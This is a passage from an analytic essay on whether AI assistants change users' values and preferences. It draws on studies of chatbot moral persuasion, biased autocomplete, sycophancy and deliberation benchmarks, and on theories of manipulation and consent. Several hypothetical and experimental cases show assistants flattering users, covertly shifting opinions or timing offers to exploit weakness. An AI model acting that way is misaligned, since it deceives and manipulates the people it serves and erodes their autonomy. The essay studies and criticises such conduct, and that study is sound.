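Teng and colleagues reported a more durable effect in April 2026, in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. They recruited 53 people, with an average age of 23, through the University of Hong Kong. Each participant rated eight acts on a scale from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promoted a relative who did poor work, and in another a teacher hit a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. After rating an act, the participant talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the act again. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants gave a final set of ratings.

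For four of the acts, the chatbot had secret instructions to change the participant's judgment. It encouraged leniency if the first rating was above 5 and strictness if it was below 5. For the other four acts, it chatted about neutral subjects, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

| Conversation | First rating | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot encouraged strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
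| Chatbot encouraged leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Both kinds of persuasion produced statistically significant changes that were still present after two weeks. But the sample was small, especially for strictness, because many participants gave none of the acts the chatbot discussed a rating below 5. A few unusual participants could noticeably change an average taken over 26 people.

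The rule that set the direction of persuasion causes a more serious problem, because the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where they might have gone anyway. Suppose a student's rating of the manager is equally likely to be 5, 6 or 7 on any given day. If she answers 7 one day and we ask again two weeks later, her new answer will be 6 on average, a drop of one point without any persuasion. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The steady average for neutral chats doesn't rule it out, because that row combines high and low first ratings, and falls in the high ones can cancel rises in the low ones.

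Teng and colleagues respond to this in their supplement by splitting the neutral ratings into those that started above 5 and those that started below. Just after the conversations, only the ratings the chatbot had tried to change had moved. This is reasonable evidence of an immediate effect, but the comparison is still imperfect. Someone who has just chatted about cats may repeat the number she remembers giving, while someone who has discussed the teacher for five minutes has a reason to reconsider the case, even if the discussion was balanced.

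To study the longer-term effect, they compared ratings just after the conversation with ratings two weeks later. High ratings in the neutral condition fell (p = 0.005), as regression to the mean would predict, while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues conclude that the persuasion lasted and that regression does not explain it. But if the neutral ratings were falling while the persuaded ones stayed about the same, the gap that the chatbot had opened was shrinking. To find out how much of the gap remained, we would need to compare the change from first rating to last in persuaded and neutral ratings that started equally high. Teng and colleagues do not report this comparison. Among ratings that started low, the neutral ones rose slightly over the two weeks, and the difference between the conditions was not significant (p = 0.12).

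They also calculated an overall persuasion index, which was still higher for the persuasive chatbot than for neutral chats at the end (p = 0.043). But for the persuasive chatbot, every move in the intended direction counted as positive, and that direction was nearly always towards the middle of the scale. For neutral chats, rises counted as positive and falls as negative. Regression to the mean would therefore raise the index for the persuasive chatbot and largely cancel out for neutral chats. Choosing the direction of persuasion at random for every rating would have avoided this problem, but the direction was random only when the first rating was exactly 5. The experiment is reasonable evidence that a chatbot can change moral judgments within five minutes, but much weaker evidence that the changes last.

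Even a lasting effect might not be a change in values, despite the paper's title. Participants rated particular acts, and the chatbot's instructions for encouraging leniency were to bring up things like motives, pressure and whether the harm could be undone. Someone who comes to imagine the teacher as exhausted and desperate may judge the blow less harshly while caring about children as much as before. Her view of the facts has changed, as Maya's did when she learned about her partner's job. A change in values should also affect other judgments, but overall the persuasive chatbot had no detectable effect after two weeks on how much punishment participants thought people deserved. It would help to ask participants about acts the chatbot had never discussed.

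### Music, loyalty and Friday burgers

Suppose Nadia's assistant plays her jazz until rock bores her. If she plays in a rock band that gives her most of her friends and income, losing her taste for rock could disrupt her life more than becoming a little less honest. The depth view still implies that Nadia herself is unchanged. The low scores for musical tastes seem to support this, but they are averages of people's judgments about imaginary strangers. Strohminger and Nichols suggest that tastes may define us more to ourselves than to others.

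A defender of the depth view can accept this by measuring how deep a trait is within a particular person's life. A trait would then be central to Nadia if many of her plans, relationships and choices depend on it, or if she regards it as part of who she is. This is more plausible than a fixed list of deep and shallow traits, but harder to apply. A recommender would need information about the band before it could treat her taste in music as shallow.

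Weakened loyalty looks like a much clearer case of changing the user. Omar has visited his old friend Karim every week for years. His assistant takes his side whenever he and Karim quarrel, and he gradually comes to feel that he owes Karim very little. When Strohminger and Nichols asked people which of two traits was more likely to survive reincarnation, they chose loyalty in 80% of the pairs that included it and being funny in only 23%. On the depth view, Omar himself has changed if his loyalty has weakened permanently and he hasn't just skipped a visit after a bad week.

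But suppose Karim has been borrowing money from Omar and has never paid it back. Many people would now say that the assistant had helped Omar to be himself. Newman, Bloom and Knobe found in 2014 that people see morally good changes as truer to a person's real self than bad ones. FORRT's *Value Judgments and the True Self*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records that Lee and Feldman confirmed this in 2025. Schwenkler and colleagues found a similar pattern with a man who survives an iron spike through the head. People were more willing to call him a different person when the injury turned him from kind to cruel (3.32 on a seven-point scale) than when it turned him from cruel to kind (2.65).

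The person's own attitude to the change also seems to matter a little. In *Addiction, Identity, Morality* (2019), Earp, Skorburg and colleagues asked people to rate how much a man's identity had changed after his moral character changed. The average rating was 75.8 if he endorsed the change and 79.7 if he did not.

So when people judge what is central to someone, they are partly judging what is good. Two observers could agree on every fact about Omar and still disagree about whether the assistant changed him, because they disagree about what he owes Karim. We could avoid this by ignoring these intuitions and comparing how Omar ranked his values before and after using the assistant. We would then find that loyalty had lost weight, whether or not Karim deserved Omar's loyalty. But welcome changes would count as deep too, so the depth of a change would no longer be a reason to object to it.

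Alice's case presents the opposite difficulty. Suppose the assistant never soothed her worries and her values haven't changed. She still sincerely ranks health near the top. But the assistant makes reordering so easy that a Friday burger has become a habit, and she now has one most days. On the depth view, nothing central to Alice has changed.

The objection is that shallow changes can stop a value from guiding what someone does without altering the value itself. Alice still cares about her health, but that no longer affects what she eats. The effect on her body is the same as if the assistant had talked her out of caring, and she may feel worse because she still cares.

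Alice may still value her health even though that concern no longer guides her dinners. One could object that values guide choices, so a concern that no longer does so is no longer much of a value. But plenty of smokers sincerely want to quit, and the pill study listed the craving for cigarettes and the desire to give them up as separate traits. We could check Alice's case by showing her a list of everything she has ordered this year. If she is dismayed and asks the assistant to stop offering burgers, she still values her health, and the habit was keeping her from acting on that value. If she doesn't mind, the value has probably weakened.

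A better reply is that something has gone wrong, but Alice's values are intact and the harm is not a change in who she is. If a landlord evicted her and her diet suffered, we would blame him for the harm without saying that he had changed her. The assistant may likewise have damaged her health, or her control over her own life, without changing her character. This reply answers the objection, but it means giving up the convenient rule for designers. If influence can do serious harm without changing anything central, designers can't exempt influence over songs and dinners from scrutiny. They would also have to notice when a user's routine no longer fits what she says she cares about.

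## Argument, habit, selection and manipulation

Suppose Alice's doctor shows her new test results and explains that one burger a week would do her no harm, so she starts having one on Fridays. Now suppose she starts because her assistant offers her a burger whenever she sounds lonely. She ends up wanting the same thing in both cases, but most people would object only to the assistant's influence. The process view explains this by how each change came about. On this view, influence is acceptable as long as the person can notice it, weigh it against other considerations and resist it. The less she is able to do so, the more the change is something the system does to her.

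This view has a practical advantage over the baseline and depth tests because we don't have to work out what Alice would otherwise have wanted or which of her traits are central to her. But we do need to know what happened between the assistant's message and her order.

### Four routes to a Friday burger

An assistant could lead Alice to her burger by giving her reasons, by repetition, by choosing what she sees or by exploiting a weakness.

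When the assistant gives the user a reason, it makes a claim, such as that her cholesterol has fallen. She weighs the claim against what else she knows and cares about, then changes her mind or doesn't. She can see the attempt to influence her, so she can ask for evidence, check with her doctor or decide that she would still rather have soup. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) calls this rational persuasion and defines it as persuading someone transparently by appealing to reason, evidence and sound argument.

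Even so, Alice can weigh only the reasons she has. If the assistant mentions her cholesterol but not her blood pressure, she may reach the wrong conclusion even if everything it tells her is true. Jones and Bergen accept that such selective use of facts may leave no clear line between rational persuasion and manipulation. They also point out that language models learn from a far wider range of arguments than any person encounters. Alice may therefore run out of objections before she has a good reason to agree.

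Repetition, by contrast, can turn a choice into a habit. On the first Friday, Alice thinks about what she wants and picks a burger. The next Friday, the assistant offers her the same order with one tap, and she enjoys it again. After a couple of months, finishing work on a Friday is enough to make her reach for her phone, and she no longer considers eating anything else.

In a simple model of this process, a habit has a strength h between 0 and 1, and each repetition closes a fifth of the remaining gap:

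hₙ₊₁ = hₙ + 0.2(1 − hₙ)

Starting from zero, the habit reaches 0.20 after one burger, 0.67 after five and 0.89 after ten. The early repetitions add the most, and they come when Alice has least reason to worry. She can notice and refuse any particular burger, but she can't tell from any single order that she is forming a habit. Later she can still break it, most easily by telling the assistant to stop offering, but first she has to start thinking about her orders again.

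A habit can also create a preference. Franklin and colleagues describe behaviour and preference as a feedback loop, in which people often do something first and come to like it afterwards. This can't be wrong in itself, since people form good habits in the same way. Someone who asks her assistant to remind her to walk every evening hopes that she will eventually go without debating it, and the permission she gave in advance matters when judging the assistant's influence.

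Repetition may affect judgment as well as action. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports an experiment in which people judged whether groups of 12 faces were more sad or more happy. On each of 300 trials, they answered, saw a biased AI's answer and could then change their own. They changed about 33% of their answers when the AI disagreed with them and 0.3% when it agreed. Although they usually kept their answers when the AI disagreed, the paper reports that working with it increased their own bias.

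Selection affects Alice before she starts to weigh her options. Suppose she would score lentil soup 8, salad 7, burger 6 and pizza 5 for tonight's dinner. The assistant shows her only the burger and the pizza, so she picks the burger. That is a sensible choice between the two, but it scores two points lower than the soup. She can weigh or refuse the dinners she is shown, but she can't weigh the soup unless she thinks of it herself. To notice the influence, she would have to know what was missing. Her best defence is to ask for other options or look elsewhere.

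So far, selection has changed Alice's dinner without changing her preferences, because she would still take the soup if someone offered it. Her preferences change later, if she gets used to burgers and forgets about soup.

*Deflecting the Value Compass* observes that even a "thinking partner" that never recommends anything chooses which considerations to raise, how to frame them and how much attention to give each one. A user could reflect carefully on every point it raises and still reach a lopsided view. But no assistant can raise every consideration, so selection alone can't be a ground for complaint.

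An assistant has to find a weakness before it can exploit it. Suppose its records show that Alice turns down burgers at noon but usually accepts them after nine at night, when she is tired, so it makes its offer at nine. It could learn to do this in training without anyone intending it. Alice notices the offer but doesn't know why it came then. She can still refuse, but the assistant has picked the time when she is least able to weigh the offer and least likely to resist it.

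Jones and Bergen explain that chat assistants might be good at this because they can ask questions, store the answers and adapt each message to the person. But their review also cites studies in which tailoring messages to people's characteristics gave only a limited advantage, so we shouldn't assume that an assistant with a long memory can get Alice to do anything.

The routes often combine. The assistant might have a good reason for Alice to have a burger, but wait until nine to give it because she won't check it then. Someone reading the transcript would see the reason but not why the assistant waited.

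### What makes influence manipulative

Most people would call the nine o'clock offer manipulative. Philosophers disagree about why, and their answers lead to different verdicts on less obvious cases.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold that manipulation is hidden influence. Klenk's *(Online) manipulation* (2021) quotes their explanation that people are not consciously aware of a hidden influence and could not easily become aware of it if they tried to understand what was affecting their decision. This separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, since arguments and threats are both made openly. It also fits Alice's case. If the assistant told her it was asking now because she usually gives in at this hour, she could take that into account.

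Klenk argues that manipulation can nevertheless be open, and collects examples. A father keeps telling his daughter that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes to New York, until she feels so guilty that she cancels her trip. An employee who wants a promotion drinks in front of his rival, a recovering alcoholic, openly hoping that she will relapse. An expert in online marketing sees more and more adverts for baby products as her 30th birthday approaches. She knows exactly why she is seeing them, but starts to doubt her decision not to have children.

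Defenders of the hidden-influence view reply that someone who knows what is going on can treat her guilt or temptation as one more thing to consider. If she can't resist it at all, they say, the other person has coerced her. This is a fair reply to the case of the father, whose daughter could discount his performance. It works less well for the marketing expert, because nobody threatened her or took away an option, and the adverts influenced her even though she knew how they worked.

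Klenk also has an argument against the hidden-influence view that does not rely on our reactions to examples. Suppose a car salesman slyly appeals to a buyer's pride to make him spend more, and the buyer notices. The hidden-influence view implies that no manipulation took place, so whether the salesman manipulated the buyer depends on how alert the buyer was. It also suggests that we could eliminate manipulation by educating buyers, without restraining salesmen. One could reply that the salesman attempted manipulation and failed, just as a thief can fail to steal. Klenk finds this amendment plausible, but notes that Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum require the influence to stay hidden.

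Claire Benn and Seth Lazar deny that manipulation must be hidden. For an influence to be manipulative, they think it is enough that it changes a person's behaviour by undermining her ability to choose in line with her own goals, for example by preying on her emotions or passing whims. Many of these weaknesses affect us even when we know about them. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, agree and add that a person can be manipulated even if she understands how the influence works.

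Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who writes about the design of choices, calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it fails to "sufficiently engage or appeal to" a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Under this definition, manipulation is a matter of degree and can include the father's open performance. But it is hard to say how much engagement is sufficient. A smoke alarm gets people out of bed without engaging their reflection, and nobody calls it manipulative. Klenk objects that we often have good reasons for unreflective feelings and actions, so an influence that produces them need not be manipulative.

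Robert Noggle treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. In his account, a manipulator tries to move someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from what the manipulator thinks they should be. He might try to cause a false belief, a desire for something the person has no reason to want, or fear out of proportion to the danger. An advert that makes people afraid of a harmless mole would be manipulative if the advertiser knew it was harmless. If he sincerely thought the mole was dangerous, he would only be mistaken. Noggle also discusses the view that manipulation is pressure that falls short of coercion, such as nagging, guilt-tripping or emotional blackmail.

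Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something, but doesn't care whether his method shows her any reasons she has for it. He may even believe she has good reasons. A father who wants his daughter to stay home because New York really is dangerous would still be manipulating her if he chose to make her feel guilty simply because it works.

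### An agreeable assistant and a missing train

An assistant can sincerely agree too much. Omar's assistant takes his side in every quarrel with his friend Karim. It is sincere in that it would give the same verdict in a private note Omar would never see. But if Karim had described the same quarrel, it would have sided with Karim.

Such assistants appear to be common. The Transmitter reports a study published in *Science* in March 2026, in which 11 leading models affirmed users' positions nearly 50% more often than human respondents did. Participants trusted the agreeable replies more and often described the agreeable models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". The people most affected may therefore be the least likely to seek a second opinion.

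The other assistant has no aim in leaving out an option. Priya asks how to get from Vienna to Rome, and it gives her three flights and a driving route. It leaves out the night train because few of the travel guides it learned from mentioned it. The same happens with other journeys, and after two years she no longer thinks of trains when she plans a trip.

| Account of manipulation | The assistant that agrees with Omar | The assistant that leaves out Priya's train |
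|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Yes, if someone deliberately concealed how readily it agrees | No, because nobody meant to hide the train |
| Too little appeal to reflection | To some degree, if its agreement stops him thinking | Hardly, because she thinks carefully about the routes she sees |
| Trickery | No, because its praise matches its own verdict | No, because nobody tried to mislead her |
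| Pressure | No, because he is free to disagree | No |
| Undermining the power to choose, openly or not | Yes, if it preys on his wish for approval | Probably not, because she still chooses sensibly given what she believes |
| Carelessness about reasons | Yes, if it aims to please him whatever the merits of his case | No, because it isn't trying to steer her |

The accounts differ on Omar's case because they differ on whether sincerity is an excuse. A friend who honestly takes our side in every quarrel is biased, but we don't usually call him manipulative. A company that trained an assistant to take everyone's side because this brought people back would be harder to excuse. On Klenk's account, we can condemn the company's choice of method even if none of the assistant's messages is insincere.

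None of the accounts gives a clear reason to call Priya's assistant manipulative, and this seems right. But on the process view, what happened can still be objectionable, because she had no real chance to notice or resist it. Manipulation is therefore only one way for a process to go wrong. We need the concept of manipulation mainly when we want to blame somebody. Whether Priya had a say in the change doesn't depend much on whether anyone intended it.

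Intention is also hard to establish in a language model. Jones and Bergen describe two ways around this. One is to define deception by its effects, so that any output that leaves people with false beliefs counts, though this would include ordinary mistakes. The other is to look for behaviour that depends on rewards or instructions. We could test Priya's assistant by offering it a commission on flights. If it mentions the train when there is no commission and leaves it out when there is, the omission serves a purpose in a sense we can measure, whether or not the assistant has intentions like ours.

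Showing that someone was manipulated would not show how much control they had lost. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, argues that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous. On this argument, experiments are needed to determine whether a particular technology reduces people's autonomy.

### Suggestions that people could refuse

Writing assistants suit such experiments because people are free to reject everything they suggest. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media was good for society, and gave some of them an assistant set up to argue for one side. The assistant's side influenced both what people wrote, as judged by 500 independent readers, and the opinions they reported in a survey afterwards.

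Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and other colleagues followed this with two more experiments, published in *Science Advances* in 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in schools. Some of them saw phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing as they typed, and could add a phrase to their essay by pressing the tab key. A control group wrote without help. Another group read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing, so that the researchers could separate the effect of the suggestions from that of the information in them.

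Afterwards, on a five-point scale, the people who had received suggestions were nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than the control group. The suggestions also had a stronger effect than the list.

About 30% of the people who saw suggestions accepted none of them, and Dolan reports a shift in this group too. That evidence is weaker than the main result because participants chose whether to accept suggestions, so those who refused them all may have differed from the control group from the start. The first experiment measured attitudes only after the writing, so it cannot rule this out.

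The second experiment largely avoided this uncertainty by measuring the opinions of its 1,097 participants weeks in advance. They wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The suggestions leaned left or right depending on the topic. As in the first experiment, people who saw the suggestions moved towards the AI's position, while the control group did not.

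Most participants called the biased suggestions reasonable and balanced, and most denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking or arguments. The researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards. Neither measure reduced the shift, as Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

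This result seems to count against the view that manipulation has to be hidden, since the opinions of people who knew about the bias shifted as much as those of people who didn't. But a defender of that view could reply that the warning revealed only part of the influence. Participants learned that the suggestions were biased, but they could not feel their own opinions changing. Whether the influence was hidden depends on which fact about it a person needs to know: who is behind it, which view it favors, how it works, or whether it is affecting her.

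The experiments are a bigger problem for the process view. Participants could see every suggestion, consider it and leave it out of their essays, so they apparently had all three of the abilities that are supposed to protect people. The suggestions still changed their attitudes, and evidently being able to reject a suggestion doesn't guarantee being able to resist its effect.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It found that people who write with an AI stop searching their own memories for ideas and instead evaluate and develop what the AI suggests. Someone who rejects a suggestion that supports testing has still spent time considering the AI's point, and may never think of the objection she would have remembered on her own. This would make the effect a form of selection, because the assistant would be influencing which of her own thoughts she has.

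In Dolan's account, Williams-Ceci mentions other possible explanations. People may adjust their attitudes to fit what they have written, or infer what they believe from their own essays. The experiments were not designed to distinguish between these explanations. They also measured only short-term effects, so we don't know whether the shifts last or whether daily use makes them grow. Because the researchers deliberately chose the bias, the results show what a slanted assistant can do, but they don't measure how slanted ordinary assistants are.

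### A comparison with organised deliberation

With an ordinary assistant, nobody has set a bias in advance, so a change of opinion could as easily be an improvement as a distortion. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) try to tell the two apart in *DeliberationBench* by comparing the assistant's influence with that of a process many people consider legitimate.

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll at Stanford in the 1980s. Organisers ask a random, representative sample of citizens for their views on a set of proposals. They then give the participants balanced briefing materials, bring them together in small groups and let them question experts who disagree with one another. Afterwards, they ask the participants for their views again.

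Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. More than half were about how chatbots should behave, and the rest were about taxes, benefits, voting, climate and energy. They recruited 4,088 Americans and randomly assigned each to one of 12 topics and one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the model, and the others talked to it about travel. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone. Participants rated the proposals on their topic from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation.

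The conversations about policy lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of the people who had one said it had changed their views. People's ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the general political questions and 1.30 points on the questions about chatbots. These averages count movement in either direction, so they include the ordinary variation in how people answer the same question twice.

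For the main test, the researchers calculated the average change in support for each proposal and compared it with the change in the original poll. Proposals that had gained support through deliberation also tended to gain support after conversations with the models. The association was statistically significant for the political questions (p = 0.02) and the chatbot questions (p = 0.01), but not among people who had talked about travel (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26). This is useful evidence that the association came from discussing the topic, though the travel group was only about a third the size of the other group, which makes a real association harder to detect. A low p-value also doesn't mean that an association is strong.

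The six models had very similar effects on people's views, even though participants rated some as much more accurate, compelling or enjoyable than others. As with the writing assistants, people's impressions of a system did not reliably indicate how much it influenced them.

The deliberative polls had brought people's opinions closer together, reducing the standard deviation, a measure of spread, by 0.13 points. After the conversations with models, the spread instead grew by 0.11 points on the political questions and 0.10 on the chatbot questions. The increase was statistically significant in itself, but it was not significantly different from the change in the travel group (p = 0.07). The gap between Democrats and Republicans had shrunk by 0.31 points in the polls but did not shrink after the conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have agreed with users more than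 political opponents would, but they did not test this.

There is a good case for using deliberation as the standard. People who disagree about taxes can still agree that citizens should hear both sides and question experts before making up their minds, so nobody has to decide in advance which way opinions should move. People who deliberate also learn something and have to deal with others who disagree with them, while an agreeable assistant may spare its user that disagreement.

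The experiment's weakness is that it compares results rather than processes. Hewitt and colleagues call their benchmark procedural, but the procedure they approve of is the one used in the polls. The main test of the models measures only how far the average opinion moved and in which direction. Suppose Ana rates nuclear power 4 and Ben rates it 6. Deliberation might bring both to 5.5, while an assistant that agreed with each of them might move Ana to 3 and Ben to 8. The average would rise from 5 to 5.5 either way, so the test would show a perfect match. It would also show a match if the experts had told the truth about nuclear waste and the assistant had produced the same average shift by lying about it.

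Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that similar changes can have different causes, and they advise against training models to match the polls. They list other limits: someone has to choose the experts and briefing materials, the ideal of deliberation comes from Western liberal democracies, and polls go out of date, which is why they left out immigration. A model might also inform people better than the poll did, in which case a difference would count in its favour. The standard is a fair way to find cases worth investigating, but matching results are not enough to clear a model.

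It would also be hard to extend to the changes in Alice, Omar and Priya. No representative sample of people has deliberated on what Omar owes Karim, and if one did, Omar could reasonably say that the matter didn't concern them.

### The rules in force

European law uses a process test, but combines it with others. Franklin and colleagues quote the 2021 draft of Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which dealt with subliminal techniques that distort a person's behaviour and cause physical or psychological harm. The version that became law is broader. Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025, also prohibits AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Several further conditions have to be met:

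- The technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- It causes them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, a system must meet all of these conditions to be prohibited. They cover how the system influences a person, whether the person decides differently than they otherwise would have, and whether the harm is serious enough. A company can't escape the prohibition merely by showing that it never meant to distort anyone's behaviour, because a distorting effect counts even without intent.

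The rule works best for a trick that leads to an identifiable and harmful decision, such as a chatbot frightening someone into emptying her savings account. It would probably not cover the shifts in the writing experiments, because a half-point change in someone's view of school tests is not a decision and does her no significant harm. The nine o'clock burgers are harder to classify, because the timing could count as a manipulative technique and a year of burgers could seriously damage Alice's health, but each order is trivial and she might have placed some of them anyway. The rule would also not cover Priya's train, since the assistant used no technique and she came to no great harm.

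OpenAI and Anthropic have their own written rules for how their models should behave, and these rules set no threshold of harm. OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The Spec is now based on five values, two of which, honesty and human agency, bear directly on manipulation. But its foundation is faithfulness to what people intend, and it treats their instructions as ordinarily the best evidence of their intent.

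This should rule out much deliberate steering, since an assistant that times its offers for Alice's weakest moments is hardly serving her intentions. A slow change is harder to detect if it also changes what people ask for. Once Alice sincerely asks for a burger every Friday, an assistant that follows her instructions looks faithful, even if its own earlier suggestions taught her to ask. The assistant would have to compare her present instructions with her earlier ones to detect the change, and have some reason to prefer the earlier ones.

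The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 contains a more explicit process test. It forbids Claude to exploit people's psychological weaknesses or bypass their rational agency, and it treats influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong. It also tells Claude not to flatter people or encourage reliance they would not endorse on reflection. These rules cover the nine o'clock offers, and they cover Omar's assistant more directly than the European law does.

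A test of disclosure works only for influence that someone knows about. Priya's assistant would pass because neither it nor its developers had detected that it was leaving out trains, so there was nothing to disclose. The chatbots in *Deflecting the Value Compass* would probably pass too, since they were instructed not to recommend anything and could have shown those instructions to anyone. Asking users would not have exposed the influence either, because their opinions of the chatbots did not predict whose value priorities had shifted. Only the comparison with a control group revealed the shift.

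## Consent to being changed

Omar has smoked for twenty years and wants to stop craving cigarettes, so he signs up with a coaching app. If the app works, he will lose a strong desire, but he can hardly object, because he asked for this. The consent view applies this reasoning to all influence, so a system changes a person in the objectionable sense when it alters their preferences in a way they haven't agreed to.

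This view leaves the decision to the person whose preferences are being influenced, so nobody else has to judge which of her traits are central or which tastes are good for her. But almost everyone who uses an assistant has agreed to something, if only by clicking a button, so we need to know what that agreement covers.

### What a user agrees to

A user might agree to use a product, to receive advice, to change in a direction she specifies, or to change in ways nobody can foresee. Each kind of consent calls for different information and different powers to withdraw.

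| What she agrees to | What she needs to know | What she must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Using a product | What it does, costs and records | Stop using it |
| Receiving advice | Whose interests the adviser serves | Ignore the advice and ask elsewhere |
| Changing in a named direction | The direction, the methods and the likely side effects | Pause or end the programme |
| Changing in unforeseeable ways | That this may happen, in which parts of her life, and who will steer it | See what is changing, and slow, stop or redirect it |

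Agreeing to use a product can't mean agreeing to all its effects, or a company could get permission for anything by mentioning it in the small print. But the agreement must cover some influence, because an assistant has to list the dinners on a menu in some order. To decide what it covers, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, such as that of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in those standards should help negotiate them. Alice would then be agreeing to what a good assistant does, much as a hospital patient agrees to what a good nurse does. So far, though, AI companies have mostly written the rules for their own models.

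Someone who asks for advice agrees to hear an opinion but doesn't agree to adopt it. In the writing experiments, participants' attitudes shifted even though they were free to reject every suggestion. Agreeing to receive advice may therefore expose people to more influence than they have in mind, so it may not be enough to count as consent to being changed.

Omar's agreement with his coach goes further, because he wants the coach to change him, but he has agreed only to a particular change. Suppose the coach notices that Omar smokes most when he is with his friend Karim, and gradually persuades him that Karim is bad company. Omar agreed to lose his desire for cigarettes, so the coach should have asked him again before weakening his loyalty to a friend. Omar might also accept the goal but reject the method, for example if the coach made him feel ashamed in front of his children. A language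 tutor needs less detailed permission, since learning Italian seldom threatens anything else a pupil cares about.

It can be hard to tell when someone has withdrawn consent. If Omar tries to cancel on the third day, he may have changed his mind, or he may be feeling the craving he hired the coach to help him resist. He could settle this in advance by agreeing that a cancellation takes effect after 24 hours. Alice's instruction to refuse all her later requests for unhealthy food had no time limit, so it is unclear whether her earlier or later self should have the final say.

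Ending a programme also doesn't undo its effects. Omar can delete the app in a minute, but that won't repair his friendship. The harder a change is to reverse, the less protection a right to withdraw provides, and the more the person needs to know before starting.

### Preferences about one's own preferences

Asking permission before every possible change would be tiresome. Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender instead learn its users' meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. They distinguish four combinations, shown here with examples from Alice's life.

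| | Something Alice likes | Something Alice dislikes |
|---|---|---|
| She is glad that she feels this way | Soup (a righteous pleasure) | Cigarettes (a righteous hatred) |
| She wishes she felt differently | Burgers (a guilty pleasure) | Exercise (a guilty hatred) |

A recommender that learns only from Alice's choices will treat soup and burgers alike, because she chooses both. Ashton and Franklin think meta-preferences are a better guide, partly because they are more stable. A fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for dinner without changing her wish to be healthy, although a chronic illness might change that wish.

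The term *conative preferences* has been used for preferences about one's own future preferences. For example, someone who dislikes mushrooms may want to enjoy them because he feels he is missing out. A guilty pleasure need not involve a wish to change. Alice may be embarrassed by her love of silly television and still want to keep it.

People also care about how their preferences change, and Franklin and colleagues call these concerns *preference-change preferences*. Omar has one if he is willing to be encouraged to give up smoking but not shamed into it. They cite the philosopher Ben Colburn, who objects to subliminal methods because they leave a person with a preference whose origin she cannot correctly understand. By contrast, someone who deliberately trains herself to like mushrooms knows where the taste came from.

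Ashton and Franklin use these distinctions to criticise technical proposals that try to stop recommenders from shifting people's preferences, including the penalty for unsafe shifts in the 2022 simulations. Some users welcome a shift. A recommender that kept everyone's tastes the same would leave the mushroom hater with a dislike he wants to lose, and Ashton and Franklin count that as a bad outcome too.

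In their scheme, a recommender would predict how an item would change a user and, before showing it to her, ask whether she was comfortable with that change. They compare this with film ratings, which let people avoid films likely to provoke certain reactions. The recommender could also tell her what it had inferred about her, such as a taste for 1970s musicals, and let her say whether this matched how she saw her own preferences.

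Film ratings, however, only describe what is in a film. The recommender would need to forecast how an item will affect a particular user, which is much harder and was unreliable even for simulated users in 2022. Most single items also don't change anyone. It would be more practical to ask Alice now and then about a general direction of change, such as whether she would like to become keener on cooking over the next three months.

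Even then, a system could influence the answer. Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender might first change a person's meta-preferences and then change her preferences with her permission. Alice's assistant could spend the spring persuading her that worrying about food is unhealthy, then ask in June whether she would like help to worry less, and she would sincerely say yes. The assistant could avoid this by relying on the answers she gave in January, but then it would have to ignore any later change in what kind of person she wanted to be.

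Alice may also have no relevant meta-preference, just as Priya has probably never considered whether she minds an assistant making her forget about trains. Treating silence as permission would let most changes go ahead without real consent, but treating it as refusal would leave the assistant hardly able to recommend anything new.

Asking Alice could create the preference it was supposed to discover, and the wording could affect her answer, as it did with the casino bets. "Shall I help you become more adventurous about food?" and "May I change what you like to eat?" could describe the same plan and get opposite answers. Franklin and colleagues add that people seem to want to be consistent, so Alice may stick to an answer she made up on the spot. The assistant could ask the question in several ways and treat conflicting answers as a sign that she hasn't made up her mind.

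As Franklin and colleagues point out, a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. If Alice loves burgers and only slightly wishes she didn't, an assistant that tried to change her taste would be meddling. Learning meta-preferences is still better than ignoring them, especially when someone has volunteered one, as Omar did. But they are further evidence about what a person wants, and a system that has influenced that person for months shouldn't treat them as independent permission.

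### Changes that nobody can assess in advance

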